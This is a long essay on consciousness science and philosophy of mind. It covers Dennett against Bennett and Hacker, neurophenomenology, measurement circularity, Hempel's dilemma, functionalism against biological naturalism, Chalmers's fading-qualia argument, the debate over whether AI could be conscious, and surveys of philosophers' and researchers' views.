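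Daniel Dennett thought that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding. Just as a small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor, he said, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, and no part of a brain can do anything like that. They joke that brains are at least as much like oceans, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. Glock adds a dilemma. If "sort of believes" describes a mental state, Dennett still has to explain what it means for a piece of tissue to be in one. If it is shorthand for a process that causes the person to believe something, it makes sense, but then only the person has a belief.

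Most neuroscientists could probably accept talk of what a part of the brain "knows" as shorthand, but they might mistake it for an explanation. Researchers have said, for example, that a split-brain patient behaves oddly because the left hemisphere doesn't know what the right one saw. Bennett and Hacker point out that the cut fibres and the division of labour between the hemispheres explain some of this behaviour, and that talk of what a hemisphere knows adds nothing to the explanation.

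Bennett and Hacker go too far when they say that the binding problem, the question of how the brain combines features such as an object's colour and shape, has no answer. One can ask how combining colour and shape lets a person reach for a red square and not a green one, without supposing that anything inside the head sees a picture. Glock, who otherwise sides with Bennett and Hacker, also thinks they are wrong to deny that the brain is the organ of thought.

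Much of the dispute is about how to describe the evidence. When an amputee feels pain in a missing foot, Searle locates the pain in an image of the body that the brain creates. Bennett and Hacker answer that it merely feels to the amputee as if the foot were there and hurting. They say they agree with Searle about what happens and disagree only about how to describe it. They also want neuroscientists to keep studying which neural structures an animal needs in order to see. *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the published debate, doubts that either side will have convinced any reader.

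### Does experience need a body and surroundings?

Noë and Thompson's (2004) objection is more about facts than words. They criticise what they call the matching-content doctrine, the idea that neuroscientists should first look for neural systems whose contents match those of experience. A neuron in V1, for instance, may respond to a vertical line in one small patch of the visual field. Someone who sees the line also sees it against a background, from a particular position, and as something they could move closer to. The neuron's response doesn't capture all of that. Noë and Thompson accept that experience causally depends on the brain, but they doubt that brain activity alone is enough for it. They think experience may also involve how an animal moves through and explores its surroundings.

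A published reply, *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness*, says that each of Noe and Thompson's arguments tries to refute the doctrine by showing that it implies a false claim. According to the reply, they never find a claim that is both false and really implied by the doctrine. For example, the content of a single V1 neuron doesn't match a whole experience, but the doctrine doesn't require it to. The doctrine does require the content of some larger neural system to match, but nobody has shown that none does.

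Movement matters while vision is developing. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers later used their sight normally, but the riders did not stretch out their paws when approaching a surface or avoid an apparent drop until they had spent some time moving freely.

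A brain-first researcher can reply that walking changed the kittens' brains. Movement may help an animal become able to see without being part of the seeing, just as a stove causes water to boil without being part of the boiling. Dreams support this reply, because dreamers see streets and faces with their eyes shut and most of their muscles paralysed. Noë has answered that dreams are less stable than waking experience, perhaps because the dreamer has no real scene to keep looking at. That might explain why a page of print changes when a dreamer looks at it again, but the dreamer is still having an experience, even if it is unstable.

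Brain stimulation provides similar evidence. Block (2004) thinks that experiences of motion probably depend on a certain kind of activity in MT, a visual area also called V5, and notes that people can have them when nothing is moving. In 2000 Alan Cowey and Vincent Walsh reported that a magnetic pulse over this area could make people see moving flashes of light. But they could not produce flashes in the blind half of one patient's visual field. He had lost V1, but not MT, on the side of the brain that serves that half. This supports the view that activity in one area is not enough, although the patient lacked another part of the brain, not a body or surroundings.

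All these dreamers and patients had spent years moving around in a body, so they can't show whether a brain that never had a body would experience anything. A neural correlate of consciousness is therefore "sufficient" only in a brain that has a normal history and is otherwise working. Most neuroscientists could accept that qualification without changing their experiments.

### How well people know their own experience

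Francisco Varela, a biologist who wrote a book with Thompson on the embodied mind, thought that neuroscientists also needed better descriptions of experience. In 1996 he proposed neurophenomenology, in which people would learn to observe and describe their experiences carefully, and researchers would use these descriptions to refine the brain recordings, and the recordings to refine the descriptions. In *The False Problem of Consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Arnau present neurophenomenology as a response to Chalmers. Varela did not think that adding an "extra ingredient" to a theory would connect experience to the objects scientists study.

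Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues published a test of the method in 2002. Four people looked at patterns of dots until a three-dimensional shape appeared. They learned to report whether they had been steadily attentive, distracted or unprepared beforehand. Patterns of synchronised brain activity before the shape appeared differed between these states. Researchers who averaged all the trials together would have treated these differences as noise. The study was very small, and training might change people's experiences or teach them what to say, but it showed that people's descriptions of their experience can help researchers interpret recordings of their brain activity.

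The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people describe even familiar experiences accurately. In 1942, 71% of 277 American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, only 18% said so. Dreams probably hadn't changed that much, so many people in at least one group must have been wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the colour-blind painter's report that he dreamed in black and white. His abilities with colours while awake are better evidence.

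Dennett had a way of using people's reports of their experience without having to trust them. A researcher accepts what people say as an account of how things seem to them, leaves open whether anything in them matches it, and tries to explain why they said it. For example, most people think they see clearly across a wide area. But if they stare straight ahead while someone brings a playing card in from the side, they can't tell its colour until it is nearly in front of them. Dennett's approach is to explain why people believe they have a wide, clear view, rather than look for a wide, clear picture in the brain. Williams and Barwich (2025) say in *Science as Intuition Pump* that critics sometimes wrongly think he simply dismissed first-person intuition.

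Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, asks what people's reports are evidence of if their conviction that red has a felt quality isn't evidence of that quality. Dennett could answer that they are evidence of what people believe. Schwitzgebel's doubts don't threaten such data, since the students did make those reports. But anyone looking for the neural basis of experience, rather than of beliefs about it, needs reports that are mostly true. Reports of whether a word appeared on a screen probably are, but reports about dreams or the edges of vision are harder to rely on.

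### Theories that need a measure, and measures that need a theory

To check a prediction about experience, researchers have to know whether the experience occurred. This is a difficulty for Seth, who wants to predict and control experience but does not promise an explanation that feels satisfying. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, notes that many philosophers of science ask for no more than prediction and control. Whether an explanation feels satisfying is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A four-year-old may get nothing from hearing that the shape of the water molecule gives snowflakes six sides, but feel quite satisfied that elves make them and like the number six.

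Sometimes they can't agree. In blindsight, people with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess far better than chance what is there. Matthias Michel accepts what they say and thinks they perceive without consciousness. Ian Phillips thinks they have a faint, degraded experience and are reluctant to call it seeing. McKilliam uses disagreements like this to describe a circle:

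1. To decide whether a doubtful case involves experience, researchers need a measure they can trust in that case.
2. To know whether they can trust the measure there, they need a theory of consciousness.
3. To choose between theories, they need to know what happens in doubtful cases.

A patient in a vegetative state may have a high score on the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which suggests consciousness, but the patient cannot confirm it.

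When the evidence is unclear, it may be reasonable for researchers to rely on the theory they already prefer, but McKilliam points out that this will tend to make them disagree more. The next generation might agree on one theory, but perhaps because its members went to the same conferences rather than because the evidence supported it.

People once had a similar problem with temperature, which they could judge only by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when the liquids felt warmer, supposed that one property caused both effects, and built thermometers. They could then measure water too hot to touch, and correct their judgments by touch when these differed from the thermometer reading. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, because each imperfect measure helps people build a better one.

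Researchers could do something similar with consciousness, starting with people whose reports nobody doubts. People can stop a word from influencing their next response if they notice it, but they find this much harder if the word is flashed and masked so that they don't see it. They also need to be conscious of a visual cue to learn quickly that its meaning has changed. If fish had the same two abilities, and lost them under masking as people do, McKilliam thinks this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that produces experience in us. The method could also correct reports. In people with mental images, imagining something can change their pupil size, and scary stories frighten them more than people without such images. Someone who claims to have images but shows none of these signs may be mistaken.

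Iteration worked for temperature partly because there was one property to find. There may be several near consciousness, such as perceptual processing and the availability of information for reasoning and speech. McKilliam compares this to Newton's method for solving equations, which can lead to different answers if an equation has more than one. To solve x² − 1 = 0, for example, one makes a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with

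(x + 1/x) / 2

Researchers who mostly trust people's reports may end up studying the availability of information, while those who mostly trust accurate guesses may end up studying perceptual processing. Each group's results could become more precise without the two converging. The same thing happens when a number is repeatedly averaged with its reciprocal. Starting from 2, this gives 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, which approach 1, while starting from −2 gives −1.25, −1.025 and −1.0003, which approach −1.

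The circle causes much more trouble for claims about fish and unresponsive patients than for experiments on healthy adults.

### Is science the wrong instrument?

McKilliam is optimistic that researchers can make progress on measurement. Love thinks that no measure could ever tell us what has experience, for the following reasons:

1. Scientific findings do not depend on anyone's point of view.
2. Experience exists only from someone's point of view.
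3. Nobody can translate a description from no point of view into one from a particular point of view.
4. So science can't explain why there is experience or settle which things have it.

DeBrota and List start from a similar contrast, but Love then compares consciousness to the meaning of life, which nobody expects scientists to discover. Love suggests testing a claim about consciousness by replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" and seeing whether the result is absurd. This test rejects good claims along with bad ones. "The meaning of life as integrated information" is absurd, but so is "propofol removes the meaning of life for the length of an operation", even though Love agrees that scientists can study how experience breaks down under anaesthesia.

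Love gives the example of 800,000 human neurons in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong, and argues that measuring how well they play can't show whether they are sentient. Even with people, no biological marker can prove or disprove that someone is in pain, so researchers still rely on what patients say. Love is right if showing sentience means proving it beyond doubt, but scientists rarely prove anything they can't observe to that standard. Love also says that behaviour, physiology and evolution strongly support our belief that other people are conscious. Scientists study all three, so scientific evidence can make it more or less likely that something has experiences. Love's argument works better against hopes of solving the hard problem.

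The physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson made a related objection in a 2019 essay and in their 2024 book *The Blind Spot*. They argue that scientists depend on experience in everything they do, so they can't step outside it and study it as one more object. For example, once physicists have explained temperature by the motion of molecules, people can easily forget that the physicists started from sensations of hot and cold, and think the molecules are more real than the sensations.

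Gomez-Marin and Arnau see a paradox in the brain-first approach. If the brain produces the world, and the brain is in the world, it must produce itself. But neuroscientists need only say that the brain produces a person's experience of the world. When a surgeon looks at a scan of her own brain, her experience depends on her brain, but her brain existed before she looked. Knowing everything through experience also doesn't mean that everything depends on experience. People know about dinosaurs only through their own experiences, yet dinosaurs lived long before there were any people.

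Gomez-Marin and Arnau make a stronger point when they say that brain injuries show a close dependence between brain and mind but not that the two are equivalent. Koch proposed in 2004, as a working hypothesis, that consciousness emerges from features of neurons, and they complain that neuroscientists now treat this as an established fact. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents physicalism as a laboratory result, but it doesn't count against using the hypothesis to plan experiments.

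### What "physical" means

In their 2019 essay, Frank, Gleiser and Thompson called the claim that there is nothing but physical reality "either false or empty". This is close to a dilemma that the philosopher Carl Hempel had raised decades earlier:

- If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false. Physicists still haven't reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, for example, and don't know what dark matter is.
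- If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what physicalists are claiming. If experience turned out to be fundamental, physicists might add it to their theories, and Chalmers's property dualism would become a kind of physicalism.

The dilemma also affects causal closure. If a finished physics included minds that act on neurons, those minds would be physical causes, and closure would still hold.

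The philosopher Andrew Melnyk replies that physicalists can rely on today's physics. They can expect it to need corrections and still think physicalism is better supported than its rivals, which is how scientists often treat their own theories. It also isn't clear that the missing physics matters to neurons, whose chemistry depends on electrons, nuclei and electromagnetism. Jessica Wilson suggests a definition that leaves more room for future discoveries but requires that nothing physical be fundamentally mental. The definitions classify three claims differently:

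| Claim | Today's physics | Any finished physics | Wilson's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain is a brain process | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Gravity makes quantum states collapse (Penrose) | Not physical | Physical, if physicists adopt it | Physical, if physicists adopt it |
| Basic laws link brain states to experiences (Chalmers) | Not physical | Physical, if physicists adopt it | Not physical |

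Wilson's definition gives the answers most people would expect, so Hempel's dilemma doesn't make physicalism meaningless. But the definition adds a condition that doesn't come from physics, so physicalists who use it can't defend the claim that nothing is fundamentally mental just by saying they trust physicists.

In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), Bas van Fraassen argued that materialism is a stance, a set of attitudes that includes deference to science, and that materialists deceive themselves when they present it as a belief about what exists. He pointed out that when physicists introduced forces and fields, materialists changed what they meant by matter and went on calling themselves materialists. Alyssa Ney defended a friendlier version in 2008, comparing physicalism to an oath to believe in whatever exists according to physics, and in nothing else. An oath can't be false, so physicalists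 escape Hempel's dilemma, but they still have to show that the oath is sensible. They can point to the success of physics, although many of its successes came from setting experience aside.

Hempel's objection doesn't affect the methodological claim that researchers should start with neurons, because they don't have to define "physical" before recording from a brain. In *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, Yang (2026) notes that Newton described gravity mathematically without explaining what it was, and recommends treating consciousness in a similar way. Yang proposes that information becomes available to conscious thought when the brain translates continuous signals into separate symbols. If so, patterns of brain activity that had varied gradually should collapse into distinct categories, a prediction that a property dualist could test as well as a physicalist.

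Ney's attitude doesn't justify excluding dualism permanently. If physicists ever added laws about experience to their theories, someone who had taken her oath would have to accept them. The attitude doesn't justify starting with neurons either, since a functionalist could take the oath and still postpone studying the brain.

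## Does the biology matter, or only what it does?

Functionalists leave the brain until later because they think a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, and something other than neurons could play it. Someone who starts with neurons may learn a lot about one way of having a mind and still miss what all minds have in common. Biological naturalists think the neurons matter more, and most doubt that today's kind of computer could ever be conscious.

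### Hungry octopuses

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the functionalist case in the 1960s. People get hungry, and octopuses presumably do too, although their brains are built very differently from ours. If hunger were identical to a particular state of the human brain, no octopus could be hungry. Putnam thought hunger was much more likely to be a functional state, one that is caused by lack of food and makes an animal look for something to eat. Very different nervous systems could then be in the same state, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

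If Putnam is right, neurons may be the wrong level for explaining the mind, much as transistors are the wrong level for explaining a spreadsheet's incorrect total. An engineer studying the chip would have trouble finding the faulty formula, and the same formula would give the same incorrect total on a different chip.

The example works better for hunger as a cause of behaviour than for the feeling of hunger. We can watch an octopus hunt, but that doesn't tell us whether it feels hungry, and a biological naturalist won't assume that it does.

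In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that Putnam had the neuroscience wrong as well. Putnam seems to assume that two brains are in different states whenever they differ in physical or chemical detail. By that standard, no two people would share a brain state. Neuroscientists don't sort brains this way. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex of many kinds of mammal by how its cells were layered, and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers combined this kind of anatomy with evidence about what each area does. Researchers can use Logothetis's recordings from monkeys to learn about human vision only because they treat V1 in a monkey and V1 in a person as the same area.

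Bechtel and Mundale also accused philosophers of describing hunger loosely and brain states strictly. Octopus hunger and human hunger are probably different when described strictly, since humans crave foods that octopuses don't. The two animals might share a brain state if brain states were described as loosely as hunger.

This is a good defence of how neuroscientists work, because it shows that they study function and anatomy together. It is most convincing for mammals, which inherited similar brains from a common ancestor. An octopus has no cortex and a computer has no comparable anatomy, so the argument doesn't show that a mind needs a brain like ours.

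### Replacing one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used an imaginary operation to argue that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He used "organisation" to mean the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation.

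Suppose that a silicon copy of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, has his organisation but no experience. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job, using tiny converters to turn chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Meanwhile he is at a basketball game, with brightly coloured uniforms in front of him and a throbbing headache. In outline, the argument is:

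1. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so his behaviour never changes.
2. He has vivid experiences at the start and, if Robot has none, no experiences at the end.
3. So his experience either disappears suddenly at one replacement or fades over many.
4. Sudden disappearance is very implausible. Swapping a single neuron back and forth would turn a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law has jumps like that.
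5. Fading is implausible too. At some point he would be seeing pale pink and feeling a slight twinge, while calmly insisting that the red was bright and his head was throbbing.
6. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers doesn't claim that this argument is a proof. It also doesn't conflict with his zombie argument, which requires only that zombies could exist under other laws of nature.

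Some biological naturalists deny that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Others allow that it might, but deny that fading is so implausible. Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists similarly in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026).

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth doubts that the chips could replace neurons, and gives two examples. The first, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. The second is Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels's finding that neurons may fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth says a perfect replacement for such a neuron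 would need a silicon-based metabolism, and concludes that Chalmers's argument "fails at its first hurdle".

This argument seems too quick, because a chip without a metabolism could still fire when the neuron would have fired, as long as it could estimate the timing well enough. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, since a real neuron may respond differently to the same signal on two occasions. A chip whose errors were smaller than this natural variation would arguably be as good a replacement as anyone could reasonably demand. Seth could answer that too many things influence a neuron's firing for a chip to estimate them all, including electromagnetic fields and diffusing chemicals, and nobody knows whether he is right.

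But even if he is, Chalmers's principle could still be true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with every conscious system being made of neurons and similar cells. It specifies what a silicon copy would experience if there were one, but not whether silicon can have the right organisation. Seth replies that we learn little about our own world by imagining something that can't happen in it. This fairly answers people who cite the argument as evidence that conscious machines are on the way. It doesn't show that biology matters in its own right, because neurons might matter only as the one material that can have the right organisation.

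### Would anyone notice the fading?

Block disputes a different step in the argument. If experience depends on biology, he says, it would change as the neurons were replaced, and anyone who calls this implausible is assuming that biology doesn't matter. The patient might not notice the change, since people often overlook large changes in what they see.

Chalmers restricted his claim to people who are rational, undistracted and functioning normally. This excludes, for example, some patients who go blind after a brain injury but insist that they can see, because their injuries have also disrupted how they judge and report what they see. The man at the basketball game has no such injury. Still, all our evidence that healthy people judge their experiences fairly well comes from people whose brains are made entirely of neurons, so it gives us little reason to expect the same of someone whose brain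 is half silicon.

Schwitzgebel points out a problem with Block's reply. We would expect consciousness to do something important in the mind. If the redness can fade without changing anything the man says or thinks, it is hard to see what it contributed before. A biological naturalist could answer that it did contribute, and that the chips now produce the same effects by other means, just as an LED can light a room without a candle's flame.

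Mogensen offers another reply, which assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic. If an experience belongs to a large pattern of activity as a whole, replacing part of the pattern needn't remove a matching part of the experience. In a summary of the paper, Mogensen says the reply's greatest weakness is that it needs this assumption.

### Stomachs, comb jellies and staying alive

Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. A computer model of a stomach, however accurate, will never digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a model of a brain to feel anything. He accepted that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could be conscious, but denied that running a program could give it those powers.

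The comparison shows that simulating a process doesn't always reproduce it, but sometimes it does. A computer that simulates someone adding up a bill also adds up the bill. In a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026, Block said that reasoning may be like this, while consciousness may be more like gravity or freezing, which a computer can model without attracting or freezing anything, but that nobody knows. Carroll objected that a person inside a simulated thunderstorm would say they were getting wet. Seth's answer to this objection is that it assumes a simulated person could feel the rain, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but treating consciousness as a kind of digestion also assumes an answer to that question.

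Block's argument in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) starts from the difference between a role and its realiser, the mechanism that fills it. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning they break when hit hard enough. Glass breaks because its molecules have no regular arrangement, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, but Block thinks the mechanism may matter too.

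Block's evidence comes partly from comb jellies, transparent sea animals whose ancestors were probably the first to branch off from those of all other animals. Their nervous system is mostly electrical and makes little use of chemical signals between neurons. Insects, mammals and the other animals that people usually think might be conscious rely on both. Block takes this as a hint that the combination allows something that electrical signals alone do not.

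This is only a hint, because comb jellies differ from insects in many other ways, and nobody has shown that they feel nothing. Chemical signals may also just make it easier for an animal to learn and to suppress unwanted responses. Those abilities could be what matters for consciousness, and a computer might have them too. Block considers this possibility himself. He told Carroll that he finds a biological requirement and the functionalist view "equally plausible", and that he doesn't have really strong evidence for the biological requirement.

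The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau complained that Block gives no mechanism. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) agrees and suggests that whatever fills a role will have a role of its own. For instance, releasing a chemical that makes the next cell more likely to fire is also something a mechanism does. Block strengthens this objection by allowing that neurons might work just as well with different ions, since he cares about mechanisms, not materials. His view then starts to look like functionalism at a finer level of detail. In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd asks whether the two sides differ only in degree. If so, they disagree about how detailed a description of a system must be to settle what it experiences, which Chandaria and colleagues regard as the main open question about the mapping problem.

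Seth goes further than Block, and argues that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. What we experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals.
2. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body, and help to regulate it. Blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, for example, so that we don't faint. Emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how this regulation is going.
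3. Regulation continues all the way down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A car factory makes cars, but a cell makes more of itself.
4. So there is no clear boundary in the brain between the processes behind experience and the living material that carries them out.

The claim about emotions helps with the mapping problem because it suggests why fear feels so different from seeing a chair. The rest of the argument is weaker. A robot could also predict its battery level and act to keep it from running out, so the value of regulation doesn't by itself explain why the regulator has to be alive. A liver also rebuilds itself as much as a brain does. This doesn't refute Seth, who says only that life is necessary, but it does show that something else distinguishes conscious tissue from other living tissue. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) makes the more general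 point that a physical difference between a living process and a simulated one doesn't show that consciousness needs the living one.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) puts the emphasis on nervous systems. He thinks flies have the relevant biological properties, and that an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. The positions compare like this:

| | What consciousness depends on | Could something artificial have it? |
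|---|---|---|
| Functionalists | The right organisation | Yes, in any material that can support the organisation |
| Searle | The causal powers of the brain | Yes, with equivalent powers, but not just by running a program |
| Block | Perhaps mechanisms such as electrochemical signalling | Yes, with similar mechanisms, possibly in other materials |
| Godfrey-Smith | Biological properties of nervous systems | Only with different hardware from today's computers |
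| Seth | Being alive | Only if it was enough like a living thing, though not necessarily carbon-based |

As de Weerd notes, dualists can be biological naturalists too.

### The argument in *Nature*

In October 2026, Seth and Block joined Tononi, who devised IIT, in applying these ideas to machines. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, conclude that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should treat it as unconscious by default. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, they give three main reasons:

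- Intelligence and consciousness are different things, so progress in one needn't bring the other.
- There are good grounds to doubt computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.
- Several theories imply that consciousness depends on what a system is physically like.

They also warn that fluent language makes people see minds that aren't there. Hardly anyone suspects that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is conscious, although Seth says it works in much the same way as a chatbot.

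The three authors doubt, for different reasons, that AI on ordinary chips could be conscious. Seth thinks a conscious system must be alive, Block thinks it may need certain mechanisms, and Tononi thinks it needs a certain physical cause-effect structure, which something lifeless could have. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives Seth's view a probability of 20%, and Block's and Tononi's 15% each. Even if no two of these views can both be right, the probability that one of them is right is only 50%, which leaves the other half for views that might allow conscious AI on ordinary chips. Someone who calls conscious AI unlikely has to be fairly confident that at least one such objection is right, and the evidence for each is thin.

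Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies how people judge their own mental states, says that when Seth, Block and Tononi separate intelligence from consciousness, they define intelligence so broadly that it covers "doing, or performing functions". Anything a psychologist could measure in a machine then counts as intelligence, and therefore not as evidence of consciousness. He argues that this view rules out AI consciousness by reasoning alone, before anyone does an experiment.

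Fleming contrasts this with research on people. By comparing conscious with unconscious processing, psychologists have linked consciousness to functions such as making information widely available and monitoring one's own mind. He also asks why consciousness alone should depend on overlooked biology, when planning and imagination might too. With Nick Shea, he has argued that researchers have to find out by experiment which functions need biological detail.

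Fleming is right that a definition can't settle the matter. If a function accompanies consciousness in people, finding it in a machine should count as some evidence that the machine is conscious. It's harder to say how much, because Block thinks information can be widely available without any experience, and workspace theorists think it can't. What a machine says about itself is particularly poor evidence, since chatbots learn from text in which people often describe their feelings. Fleming's criticism also doesn't address the doubts about computational functionalism, because he was answering only the first of the three reasons.

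Block and Fleming both cite Terry Bisson's short story "They're Made Out of Meat", in which alien explorers can't believe that creatures made of meat could think. Fleming reads it as a warning against judging minds by what they are made of. Block enjoys the joke too, but he still suspects that the biological material matters.

### The missing case

Healthy, awake people have both living neurons and the functions that functionalists care about, so their being conscious doesn't show which of the two matters. Anaesthesia helps a little. Under propofol, neurons stay alive and keep rebuilding themselves, but experience usually stops, so living neural tissue isn't enough for consciousness. Testing whether it's necessary would mean removing the biology while keeping the function, and nobody has done that to a brain.

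Cochlear implants come closest to testing whether the biology matters. The electronic implant takes over from damaged sensory cells in the ear, and the person hears. But few researchers think that the experience of hearing occurs in those cells, so the implant shows only that electronics can supply the brain with signals it can use.

Suppose surgeons could replace a whole visual area with a chip, and the patient said that colours looked the same as before. Functionalists would have predicted this report. So would Block, if the chip sent the usual signals to the areas that control speech, because the patient would then say the same thing whatever the colours looked like. We therefore couldn't use the report to decide between the two views, and the unfolding argument against IIT raises the same difficulty.

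Seth suggests an experiment that doesn't depend on reports. Researchers can measure whether a broad description of brain activity is enough to predict what the brain will do next, or whether finer details improve the prediction. In a properly working computer, hardware details don't improve predictions made from the software. If neural details below some level were similarly unhelpful, a chip would have to copy neurons only down to that level. Otherwise, a replacement would be much harder to build, but the experiment still wouldn't show that the extra detail affects experience.

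Starting with the brain is a sensible way to study consciousness, but it can't show that only brains are conscious. People who wanted to understand flight also began with birds, which have both wings and feathers. They learned that feathers weren't necessary by building machines without them and seeing whether they flew. Nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine is conscious.

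## What surveys say researchers and philosophers believe

People often ask what experts think when no experiment can settle a question about consciousness, but experts are poor judges of what their colleagues believe. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, then asked philosophers to guess the results. Their paper *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) reports that the guesses were quite inaccurate.

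### Philosophers

In late 2020 they ran a larger survey and invited 7,685 philosophers, from universities in six English-speaking countries and from elsewhere if they published in English. The 1,785 who completed it (23%) gave these answers, according to Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*:

| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
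| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism (there is no such thing) 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |

People could choose more than one answer, and only about 1,000 answered the questions on theories of consciousness and the hard problem.

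In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, a bare majority accepted physicalism, and dualism was the second most popular theory of consciousness. But they offered "dualism" as a single option, so we can't tell how many of the dualists believe in a soul and how many are property dualists like Chalmers. They didn't list idealism as a theory of consciousness, though 6.6% chose it on a separate question about the external world.

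Almost twice as many philosophers think there is a hard problem of consciousness as reject physicalism. If the people who answered both questions were typical, at least 30% of philosophers accept the hard problem but don't call themselves non-physicalists. This position is consistent. Levine held something like it in 1983, and physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts hold something like it too.

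Philosophers of mind are slightly more likely than other philosophers to choose physicalism (67% against 61%, leaving out everyone who answered "other"). These figures can't be compared directly with the 52% in the table, which would be about 62% if it also left out those answers. Philosophers of mind are also more likely to find zombies inconceivable (27% against 20%). Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference between specialists and others on the hard problem or on theories of consciousness. Philosophers of cognitive science, who work more closely with experimenters, lean somewhat further towards physicalism and are less inclined to accept a hard problem.

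Belief in God predicts a philosopher's view of the mind much better than any of these specialisms does. Philosophers who believe in God are less likely to accept physicalism. The correlation is −0.52, so belief in God accounts for about 27% of the variation in views on physicalism.

Philosophers' opinions hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, support for physicalism went from 56.5% to 57.4%, while the share who thought zombies possible fell from 23.3% to 19.9%. There is no sign in these figures that philosophers were already moving toward idealism, which has recently interested Koch. Panpsychism may be an exception. It wasn't an option in the 2009 survey, and Philip Goff considers its inclusion in 2020 a sign that philosophers now take it seriously.

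### People who study consciousness

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness holds the field's main scientific conference. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 166 researchers who attended in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers, and about 39% were graduate students.

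Two of the results seem to conflict. About 67% said that explaining all the functions and behaviour would still leave something about consciousness unexplained. But about 67% also said that we could have a complete biophysical explanation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% must have said yes to both.

Some of them may have been inconsistent, but a person could sensibly hold both opinions. A biological naturalist, for example, could say that an account of functions leaves out the biology and that a biophysical account would include it. Francken's group admits that the question about functions was ambiguous. Some people may have thought it was about whether consciousness has a purpose.

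The researchers agreed most about Mary, with about 90% saying that she learns something new when she leaves her black-and-white room. Many physicalists say the same, so this answer doesn't make the researchers dualists.

About 34% of respondents thought zombies were possible "given the laws of physics as they are", but this result is harder to interpret. Chalmers could answer either way, depending on whether "the laws of physics" include his psychophysical laws. So the 34% isn't comparable with the 24% of philosophers who called zombies metaphysically possible.

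Francken and colleagues also asked whether each of ten theories was promising. The share who said yes was:

- 61% for predictive processing, on which the brain constantly guesses the causes of its signals
- 58% for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT)
- 54% for higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it
- 45% for integrated information theory (IIT)
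- 14% for quantum theories, which 54% rated as unpromising

The idea that respondents found most promising was hardly a theory of consciousness at the time. Francken's group suggests that a newer idea may look more promising because fewer people have tested it.

*An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018), which covered 249 people, found much lower support for workspace theory than Francken's survey did, at 28%. But that figure counts only people who thought it the *most* promising theory, while Francken's respondents could approve of as many theories as they liked. Among non-experts, IIT was the most popular theory, at 22%. Michel and colleagues suspected that enthusiastic media coverage had helped it, and thought its mathematics might also impress people. Their group included Hakwan Lau and Megan Peters, who later signed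 the letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

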